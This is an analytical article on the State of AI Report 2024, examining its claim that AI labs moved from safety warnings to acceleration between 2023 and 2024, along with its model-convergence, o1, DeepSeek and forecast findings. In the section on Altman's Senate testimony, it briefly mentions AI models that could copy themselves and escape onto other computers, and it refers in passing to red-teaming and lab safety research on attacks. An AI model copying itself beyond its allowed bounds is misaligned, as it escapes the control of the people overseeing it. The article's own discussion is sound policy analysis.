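# The State of AI Report 2024 and its claim that AI had moved from safety to acceleration

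## What is the State of AI Report, and what was the safety debate like before the 2024 edition?

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck about artificial intelligence (AI) that the investor Nathan Benaich has produced every year since 2018. His venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, publishes it. In the seventh edition, released on 10 October 2024, Benaich and a colleague reported that the leading models were becoming similar in ability, that Chinese labs were catching up, and that OpenAI's o1 had introduced a new way to improve models. They also reported a "vibe shift" from safety to acceleration, the stance that companies should develop and deploy AI faster, with few restraints.

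The starting point for the claimed shift from safety to acceleration is 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly warned of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Their warnings mostly concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 that mainly meant OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Who makes the report, and how

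Benaich earned a PhD in cancer research at Cambridge before he became an investor. According to the history on Air Street Press, his firm's publication, he started the report with fellow investor Ian Hogarth, and they wrote the 2018 to 2022 editions together. Hogarth then stepped back from writing it to chair the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce (Benaich, 2023, *State of AI Report 2023*), a new team for studying the risks of advanced models.

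Benaich and Chalmers (2024) both signed the closing slide of *State of AI Report*, which thanks the reader. Alex Chalmers was platform lead at Air Street and had earlier advised technology companies, start-ups and investors on policy and positioning. The publisher's reference sheet (Benaich, *State of AI Report*) lists Benaich as sole author since 2023, which does not match the two signatures.

The deck has about 210 slides in five parts: research, industry, politics, safety and predictions. A typical slide has a headline, a one- or two-sentence summary, a few bullet points and often a chart. The tone is jokey, with one headline about the end of "OpenAI's reign of terror" and another that plays on living and dying by "the vibes".

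Benaich and Chalmers call the report a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen", and Air Street Press describes the aim as "opinionated analysis" that can serve as a field guide for busy practitioners. *AI's Year in Review*, an outside summary of the 2022 edition, describes the two investors going through research papers, industry surveys, financial reports and funding news. The report is therefore a selection by people at an investment firm rather than a systematic review, which would fix its search terms and rules for inclusion in advance. Air Street added a survey of practitioners only in 2025.

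This matters much more for a claim about an industry's mood than for a price or a benchmark score, which a reader can look up. The reader learns from such a claim that two well-placed people noticed a change, but not how many companies or researchers changed their minds.

The report does have some checks. Benaich and Chalmers thank twelve people for "critical review". Most seem to come from outside the firm, though one, Corina Gurau, was among the Air Street staff Benaich thanked for producing the previous year's edition. Benaich and Chalmers also declare "a number of conflicts of interest" because they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. The declaration doesn't name the companies but refers readers to Air Street's list of investments.

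The archive page for *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) covers gene editors from the company Profluent, and the deck covers an image model from Black Forest Labs. In *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Benaich mentioned both companies as investments of his. He may have invested in either one after October 2024, but someone reading only the slides would not think to ask whether he had a stake.

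Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. That can be true even though his firm makes money when AI companies grow. It is less clear how this interest would bias a claim about safety. An investor might like to hear that the industry has stopped worrying, but might equally have money in a company that markets itself as cautious (Hogarth did, as the 2022 edition discloses). The conflict is a reason to want evidence beyond the authors' impression, though it doesn't make the claim false.

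### Safety in the earlier editions

For its first three years, the report had no section on safety. State of AI (2018) lists sections on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) had a section on China, and *State of AI Report 2020* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2020) highlights police facial recognition and the supply of computer chips as policy themes. Air Street Press later explained that the industry, apart from a small group of dedicated researchers, was "by and large uninterested" in safety. In those years, debate about the ethics of AI was mostly about biased algorithms and automated decisions.

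Safety entered the report in 2021, with five consecutive slides in the politics section. State of AI (2021) presents a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who put the median date for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution at 2052. Another slide covers a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, 68% of whom wanted safety to get more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The slide that people remembered reports that fewer than 100 researchers at seven leading organisations worked on alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI systems goals that fit with human ones. Air Street Press recalled that the headcounts upset a few technology companies, none of which would supply a more accurate, higher figure.

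*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) gave safety its own section "for the first time". The section opens with old warnings from Alan Turing, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky, then moves to opinion surveys. In a poll of language-processing researchers, nearly 40% of those who took a side thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Other slides explain safety methods, such as training a model on human rankings of its answers or deliberately attacking it to find its faults.

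The best-known number from that edition is its estimate that 300 researchers worked full-time on AI safety. The slide with the estimate also mentions new non-profit labs (State of AI, 2022), but the launch post, *State of AI Report 2022*, places all 300 "at large AI labs" and compares them with "under 100" the year before (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022). The number of safety researchers probably grew, but the apparent tripling is not a reliable measure of how much, because the 2021 figure covered only long-term alignment at seven chosen organisations, some of them academic. *State of AI Report 2021* acknowledges that this figure could not describe the whole field (Benaich and Hogarth, 2021).

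A chart in the same part compares money for safety with money for making AI more capable. It shows that safety funding was smaller than DeepMind's 2018 operating costs, even with all of Anthropic's fundraising counted as safety money. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as a declared goal, but the lab also builds frontier models, so a stricter count would have made the gap wider. Hogarth was an angel investor in Anthropic at the time, as disclosed on the conflicts slide in the 2022 State of AI deck.

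Until 2022, the report said that too few people cared about safety. In 2023, Benaich wrote that safety had "shed its status as the unloved cousin" of AI research and that governments were paying attention. Perrigo's TIME article *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (2023) called the report a "popular bellwether" for the industry and led with its finding that governments had still made little concrete progress on regulation.

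The State of AI Report 2022 credited Nitarshan Rajkumar, then a PhD student at Cambridge, with particular help on safety. Neither he nor Hogarth is listed as an author on the 2024 edition. If that edition sounds less concerned about safety, the change in writers may be part of the reason.

### The warnings of 2023

The year's safety debate became public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs would not act. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

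The people who ran the leading labs had different proposals. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw those licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. State of AI (2023) records that he also proposed licences for powerful models and compulsory independent audits on a "world tour" in May and June.

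On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published the shortest and most famous of the warnings, its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 and stressed that three of them headed leading AI companies, namely Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

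The sentence proposes no pause, law or limit on what a company may build or sell, so a chief executive could sign it and still launch new products without contradicting it. In the 2023 State of AI deck, Benaich's team called it "milder" than the March letter and thought that the lab leaders had signed under pressure from the research community. In his launch essay that October, Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023), Benaich described ChatGPT as one of the fastest-growing internet products ever. The signatories' companies were already selling products in 2023, so a company's later sales drive is weak evidence, taken alone, that its leaders had changed their minds.

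Governments reacted quickly. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak reposted the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported. The White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months before, but the Biden administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk.

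Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Russell. He warned, more specifically than Altman had, that within two or three years AI systems might help many more people carry out attacks with biological weapons, and spoke of an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chips to finished models, set up a system for testing and auditing powerful new models, and pay for research into testing methods, since nobody yet knew how to test the models well.

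In the meantime, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety knowledge. Anthropic also published a policy under which it would hold back development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. These commitments are a better test of whether the labs later changed course than the one-sentence statement, because a company can visibly break them.

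There was no consensus on extinction risk, and the 2023 State of AI deck includes a slide on the sceptics. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, denied that any existing AI technique could cause human extinction, however far it was scaled up. The investor Marc Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis. At Meta, Yann LeCun thought it was premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a design for "even dog-level AI", and his colleague Joelle Pineau called the talk of extinction "unhinged". Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute had a different objection, that the focus on extinction distracted from existing harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Meta's best-known scientists therefore had no warning to take back. A shift among "companies that warned" can only refer to a few firms, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and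 Anthropic.

The high point came on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Several governments and leading companies also agreed that states should help test new models before release. Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and Hogarth stayed on as its chair.

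The 2023 edition, published three weeks earlier, predicted that global governance would get no further than "high-level voluntary commitments". A year later, the promises made at Bletchley and at a follow-up summit in Seoul were still voluntary, and Benaich and Chalmers marked the prediction correct.

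## What did the 2024 edition find about the leading models, and have the findings held up?

The 2024 edition's technical findings have broadly held up. The best models are still close together, models that work through a problem before answering are now common, and Chinese labs are near the front but do not lead overall. The main exception is the claim that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had caught up with closed ones.

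### Convergence among the leading models

For much of the year before October 2024, GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. On slide 12, Benaich and Chalmers reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 and xAI's Grok 2 had "all but eliminated this gap", and that models from the best-funded labs now scored within a few points of each other on individual skills. On slide 15, they described Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model to catch up with the proprietary ones. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train it, so frontier models were still expensive to make.

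Scores this close are a poor way to rank models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but lost to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Benaich and Chalmers suspected that many such gaps came from how testers had set up the tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later ran both tests with a newer version of Claude, which beat GPT-4o by 88.3 to 87.2 on MMLU and by 78.0 to 72.6 on MMLU-Pro. Researchers at Edinburgh also found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they analysed.

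Another problem is that test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this by giving models new questions that matched a popular maths test in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and models more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to drop further. Only some model families showed the pattern clearly, so leaked questions probably can't explain the whole convergence.

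Benaich and Chalmers also used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In 2024 it gave GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o mini the same score, and ranked GPT-4o mini above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Critics suspected that voters were rewarding writing style. The site has since offered a ranking that tries to separate style from content.

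The blogger ndurner objected to the claim about Llama, which had done much worse than its rivals on a new OpenAI benchmark. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine learning models. Each agent had 24 hours per contest. Llama won a medal in 3.0% of attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and GPT-4o in 8.7%. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o is within the margin of error, which fits the convergence claim, but Llama trailed GPT-4o by too much for chance to explain.

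Llama fell behind largely because it often failed to produce a valid entry. It produced one in 27% of attempts, against 55% for GPT-4o, and roughly 11% of its valid entries won medals, against 16%. The set-up may also have favoured GPT-4o, because Chan and colleagues chose the software that steers the agents by testing three options on that model, whose medal rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% across them. Still, ndurner had a point, since Llama could match its rivals at answering questions and fall well behind on a day-long task.

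The leading closed models have remained close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena ratings from March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Under the Elo formula used in chess, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters prefer its model about 53% of the time. The same report found that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025, so the Llama finding was accurate for a year at most. By October 2026, Benaich was describing a three-lab race, with Anthropic ahead on a combined index of test scores and Google ahead in user votes.

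Convergence could also help explain the claimed shift from safety to acceleration. Benaich and Chalmers noted that companies with similar models have to compete on new capabilities and product features. That would give a lab a reason to sell harder even if nobody there had changed their mind about the risk of human extinction.

### o1 and the cost of longer answers

In September 2024, OpenAI moved ahead again with o1, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Its gains came partly from inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training.

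An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. o1 first generates a long "chain of thought", in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make similar ones more likely. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more computing per answer. The charts use a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing. Benaich and Chalmers described o1 as "shifting compute" away from training, but OpenAI's charts suggest that longer chains of thought supplemented training rather than replacing it.

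The most striking result came from the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. Benaich and Chalmers gave o1's score as 83.83, against 13.4 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 83.3 for o1, a majority-vote score based on its most common answer to each question over 64 tries. The deck's GPT-4o figure is also a majority-vote score, so the comparison was fair, but a user who asks once should expect the single-try performance, which was 74.4 for o1 and 9.3 for GPT-4o. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gave o1's single-try score, 74%.

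On the same slide, Benaich and Chalmers quoted prices of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, but these were for o1-preview, the early version that customers could use at the time. o1-preview scored only 44.6 on a single try and 56.7 by majority vote. A reader in October 2024 could easily have assumed that the model scoring 83 was already available at those prices. That model was the full o1, which OpenAI later listed at the same price.

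Suppose that someone asks o1-preview a 500-token question and it generates 10,000 output tokens, most of them in the hidden chain of thought, which OpenAI bills as output:

- **Input:** 500 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0075
- **Output:** 10,000 × $60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.60

The o1-preview answer costs about 61 cents in total. The deck calls o1-preview "3-4x more expensive" than GPT-4o, which implies GPT-4o prices of about $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token GPT-4o answer to the same question would cost 1 cent. The deck is right about the price per token, but the o1-preview answer costs about 61 times as much because it is also 20 times as long. A majority vote over 64 o1-preview answers would cost about $39.

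The extra money did not help with everything. Slide 14 mentions weak spatial reasoning and terrible chess. OpenAI's own evaluators did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on its puzzle test, ARC-AGI.

The objection about cost proved temporary. In the 2026 edition, Benaich cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an answer as good as the 61-cent one would cost less than half a cent two years later.

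### Chinese labs and export controls

On slide 37, Benaich and Chalmers placed the best models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and 01.AI level with the "second-most powerful tier" of American frontier models, with particularly good results in maths and coding. For this comparison they relied heavily on Chatbot Arena, a ranking whose flaws they describe on slide 19.

The Chinese labs were working under US export controls. Soon after the 2023 edition, the US restricted sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which earlier rules had allowed in China. It also blocked some shipments that would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment before deadlines. Chinese chips were not yet a good substitute. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910B nearly matched those of an older Nvidia chip, but four out of five were reportedly defective.

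Chinese labs therefore tried to do more with each chip. DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a few parts of a large network for each token. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or about 6%, per token. DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. 01.AI focused more on building a large Chinese-language dataset, because public collections contained relatively little Chinese.

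In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Guo and colleagues started from V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a score relative to the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. The more common method needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Leaving it out saves a lot of memory and computing. R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME.

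The finished R1 was about as good as o1 in maths and parts of programming, but worse at science questions and factual recall:

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Maths problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
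| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Software engineering | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's lead on the AIME is less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam. The two models were also tested under different conditions. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from mainland China.

R1 did not show that chips had stopped mattering. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, but that excludes the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. Air Street Press (2025) called the panic over DeepSeek's "$5M training run" overblown, because cheaper runs led companies to do more of them and buy more chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, and any it bought before the ban would have kept working afterwards. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that V3's training data included many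 web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's models may have learned partly from OpenAI's.

The 2025 edition still had OpenAI in the lead, with China "a credible and popular #2". Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the open model developers most often adapted, and accounted for 40% of new adaptations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argued that this openness helped Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power.

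How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites an Epoch AI estimate that they are seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows the best American model scoring 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

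In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted its wins on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. K3 also reached first place on Arena's web development ranking, but no Chinese model had taken and held first place overall when the State of AI Report last updated its page on the question.

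Chinese labs have done better in usage than in test scores. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The ranking excludes people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't measure the whole market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still leading in October 2026, so "second tier" remains a reasonable description of the Chinese models' capabilities, though not of how widely developers use them.

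### The ten forecasts

The 2024 deck ends with ten forecasts for the following year. The authors graded five as hits, two as partials and three as misses, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a short reason for each grade:

| Forecast | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can't code makes a viral app or website | Hit | Formula Bot drew 100,000 visitors overnight |
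| Labs change how they collect data as court cases reach trial | Hit | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors; OpenAI's paid content deals |
| An open-source model beats o1 on a range of reasoning tests | Hit | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Challengers make no real dent in Nvidia's position | Hit | Nvidia still dominant |
| A conference or workshop accepts a paper by an "AI Scientist" | Hit | Acceptance at a workshop |
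| A state's investment of over $10 billion in a US lab triggers a security review | Partial | Infrastructure partnerships, no direct investment in a lab |
| The EU softens the early application of its AI Act | Partial | Phased obligations and a voluntary code |
| Investment in humanoid robots trails off | Miss | It rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion |
| Apple's research speeds up AI on personal devices | Miss | Apple's research did not drive the trend |
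| A game built around generative AI breaks out | Miss | Not yet |

The self-grading has some value because it comes with published reasons that readers can dispute. Some grades look generous. R1's three cited wins over o1 were by less than a point each, and it lost on other tests. A settlement over past copying isn't clearly a change in how a lab collects data. The investment forecast got a partial, although the stated reason is that no such investment happened. Lowering each of these three by one grade would give three hits, three partials and four misses, or 45% with half credit for partials, instead of the published 60%. The miss for the Apple forecast, however, seems strict, because Apple had shipped AI that runs on its devices.

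An older forecast has a more serious problem. The State of AI Report promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. Yet the scorecard notes that the 2024 deck "broadened" a 2023 forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, so that it also covered building one. Benaich and Chalmers then marked the forecast correct, partly because of reports that Altman was raising money for chips.

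Across all editions, the authors count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses from 69 forecasts, or 57% if partials get half credit. This record is hard to judge because they attach no probabilities to their forecasts. Nvidia keeping its lead was presumably much more likely than an open model catching o1 within a year, but each counts as one hit.

None of the ten forecasts concerned safety. The scorecard doesn't list any of the October 2023 forecasts under safety either, and those came out at the height of the extinction warnings, so the omission is weak evidence of a vibe shift. Benaich and Chalmers could have predicted, for example, that a leading lab would weaken a published safety commitment within a year. Without a forecast of that kind, we can't tell from their record whether they were right about the shift.

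## What did the report mean by a shift from safety to acceleration, and how good was its evidence?

Benaich and Chalmers meant that companies that had warned of extinction in 2023 were mainly trying to sell products a year later. Their evidence fits OpenAI well and Anthropic badly, and they offer very little on Google DeepMind. The evidence doesn't show that governments had lost interest in safety or that AI had become less dangerous.

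### The claim and its wordings

The deck's safety section has 29 slides after its title page, and only two are about the shift. On slide 175, headed "Safetyism to accelerationism: a major vibe shift has occurred", Benaich and Chalmers sum up 2023 as "AI is dangerous" and 2024 as "Plz use my app". In the executive summary on slide 8, they add a motive, writing that "companies that previously warned us about the pending extinction of humanity" now need more business customers and app users.

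Slide 176 traces the start of an "existential risk backlash" to OpenAI's board crisis. On 17 November 2023, directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive. Employees rebelled, Microsoft (OpenAI's main backer) intervened, and Altman returned with a new board. Benaich and Chalmers concluded that "one side clearly emerged on top".

In the launch post, Benaich made the softer claim that talk of existential risk "has cooled off", especially after the "abortive coup" at OpenAI. In its launch newsletter, Air Street Press (2024) announced a "massive vibe shift" in which existential risk had taken "a back seat" as companies tried to make money. These claims differ, since a debate can cool without anyone wanting faster development. On the report's current archive page, Benaich mentions only "a changing public debate about AI risk".

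The board crisis is weaker evidence than the headline on slide 176 suggests. Benaich and Chalmers admit that the full circumstances are unknown, and they mention an alleged culture of secrecy as well as disagreements about safety. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), a critic of Altman, cites two books on the firing as further evidence that Altman can't be trusted. If the directors acted mainly out of distrust, his return was a defeat for them but not a judgment about extinction risk.

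The departures that followed are easier to interpret. OpenAI lost two prominent safety advocates, but both continued working on safety elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had worked on controlling AI more capable than people, moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

### Five explanations for a cooler debate

The deck gives one reason for the shift, the need for sales, while the follow-up essay, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, gives five. The essay mentions Mark Zuckerberg's gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and an "incoming administration", so it dates from between the November 2024 election and the January 2025 inauguration.

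The first reason is that safety advocates "got a lot of what they wanted". Britain had built a respected safety institute, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were giving their most powerful models to the British institute or its American counterpart for testing before release. Several US national security bodies had also seen o1 early.

The second is that labs were now publishing a lot of safety research, much of which "isn't that scary". Many of the attacks it described were convoluted and worked only under conditions that would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory.

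Third, the AI abilities people feared most had not appeared. Air Street Press considered AI's contribution to biological weapons "more hypothetical than real" and thought AI agents were too brittle for the most sophisticated kinds of misuse. Predictions that deepfakes would wreck an election had not come true either. On slide 172, Benaich and Chalmers cite an Alan Turing Institute study that found AI-enabled disinformation had no impact on that year's British or European elections.

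The other two reasons are companies' commercial and political incentives. Companies needed revenue, and strict regulation would make it harder to raise money while their business models were unproven. As Trump's return became more likely, companies that had stressed their political neutrality in 2022 and 2023 also began to present themselves as champions of American values. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their technology to military use.

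The first three reasons could justify worrying less, while the last two would lead a company to keep quiet however dangerous it thought AI was. Air Street Press doesn't try to work out how much each contributed, which leaves open whether companies had learned that AI was less dangerous or were mainly trying to sell it. The political explanation also has a timing problem. Trump won less than four weeks after the deck came out, so only the expectation of his victory could have affected what Benaich and Chalmers saw.

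Air Street Press rejects the more cynical theory that the warnings were a ploy for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. JD Vance, the 2024 Republican vice-presidential candidate, had accused big technology companies of this. As counter-evidence, Air Street Press cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties and legal liability on the developers of large AI models. Air Street Press argues that big companies should have welcomed the bill if they wanted to hurt their open-source competitors, but they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it.

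This argument works best for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 even after legislators had removed its most controversial parts, including a new government body to oversee frontier models. Meta's opposition is weak evidence, because Meta releases open-weight models and its leading scientists had dismissed the extinction warnings. Anthropic supported the amended bill. A company could also dislike SB 1047 and still want a different law, such as a licensing scheme it had helped design, so the episode is good evidence against the crude version of the theory but not against every version.

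### What the companies said

Slide 175 illustrates a change in what companies said but does not quantify it. One simple measure would be the share of public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that mentioned catastrophic risk each year. Without such a measure, a reader can't tell whether the warnings became rarer or whether product launches merely drew attention away from them.

The commercial motive is plausible. The launch newsletter describes OpenAI as having billions in revenue but no visible path to profit, with the cost of a single training run heading towards hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That explains why OpenAI would advertise more, but it doesn't explain why the company would also cut back on its warnings.

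Altman provides a better test, because he testified to the Senate both before and after the claimed shift. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying in May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* reports that his "number one" recommendation was a licensing agency. According to the Star Herald, he wanted the agency to block models that could copy themselves and escape onto other computers.

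On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He also doubted that the government's standards agency, NIST, needed to set AI standards, though he thought it could help (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). But when the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far".

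Altman's written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), has one short paragraph on safety. He acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AI that can tackle complex problems in many fields at a human level) would create "new risk areas", but expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Most of the rest is about investment, infrastructure and American leadership. He was asking for lighter oversight even though he was confident that AI would reach this level during Trump's term.

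The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused Altman of acting as if AI posed "no major downside risks". That is slightly unfair, since Altman did mention risks, but he did not repeat anything like the extinction warning he had signed. The setting probably had some effect, since the hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race" and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. But it can't account for the whole change, because Altman had gone from proposing government licences to opposing government approval.

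This testimony came seven months after the deck and under a new president, so it can't show OpenAI's position in October 2024. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence of its position then. Together they are good evidence that at least one company had moved in the direction Benaich and Chalmers described.

Anthropic is a much worse example of the shift. Air Street Press contrasts Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress about biological weapons with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which it calls a "15,000 word techno-optimist manifesto". Amodei did set out to describe how well things could go, but in a passage quoted in Polymathic's *Article analysis*, he also wrote that most people underestimated both the benefits of AI and "how bad the risks could be". In another passage, reproduced by societas.online, he explained that he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing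 standing between us and" a fundamentally positive future.

In his 2023 testimony Amodei was asking Congress for safeguards, while in his 2024 essay he was describing a world in which safeguards had worked. He never withdrew the warning, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the essay's January 2026 sequel was a long account of the dangers. In 2024 Anthropic gave Britain's safety institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published some of the year's more worrying safety research.

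Meanwhile, ordinary companies were writing about AI risk more often. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning it rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024. The count covers AI risks of every kind, including a bank's concerns about faulty software, not just extinction. But it shows that the claimed shift was confined to a few AI labs and was not a general loss of interest in risk among businesses.

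### What governments did

The deck has evidence in both directions on governments. SB 1047 could support either. The bill had the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, as a sponsor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. Yet California's legislature had passed it first, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats as a sign of growing political concern about existential risk. (Cruz later described the bill as "overwhelmingly defeated", which is wrong.)

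The Republican platform is clearer evidence of a backlash, because it promised to repeal President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required labs to notify the federal government and share safety test results before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, slightly more than GPT-4 had needed. The platform did not, however, mention the American safety institute. France, which was due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, renamed it the "AI Action Summit" and wanted to focus on AI's benefits.

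On the other side, the United States, Japan and Canada had followed Britain in setting up safety institutes. Britain was also spending £59 million on a "gatekeeper", an advanced AI system meant to reduce the risks from other AI agents in areas such as energy and healthcare. The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act in March 2024, after France and Germany had lobbied to weaken it. Much of the Act deals with uses such as social scoring and facial recognition, so it is better evidence of interest in regulation than of fear of extinction. But *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that in October 2024, the month the report came out, Bengio, one of the people most closely associated with the extinction warnings, became chair of a European Commission working group on a code of practice for AI.

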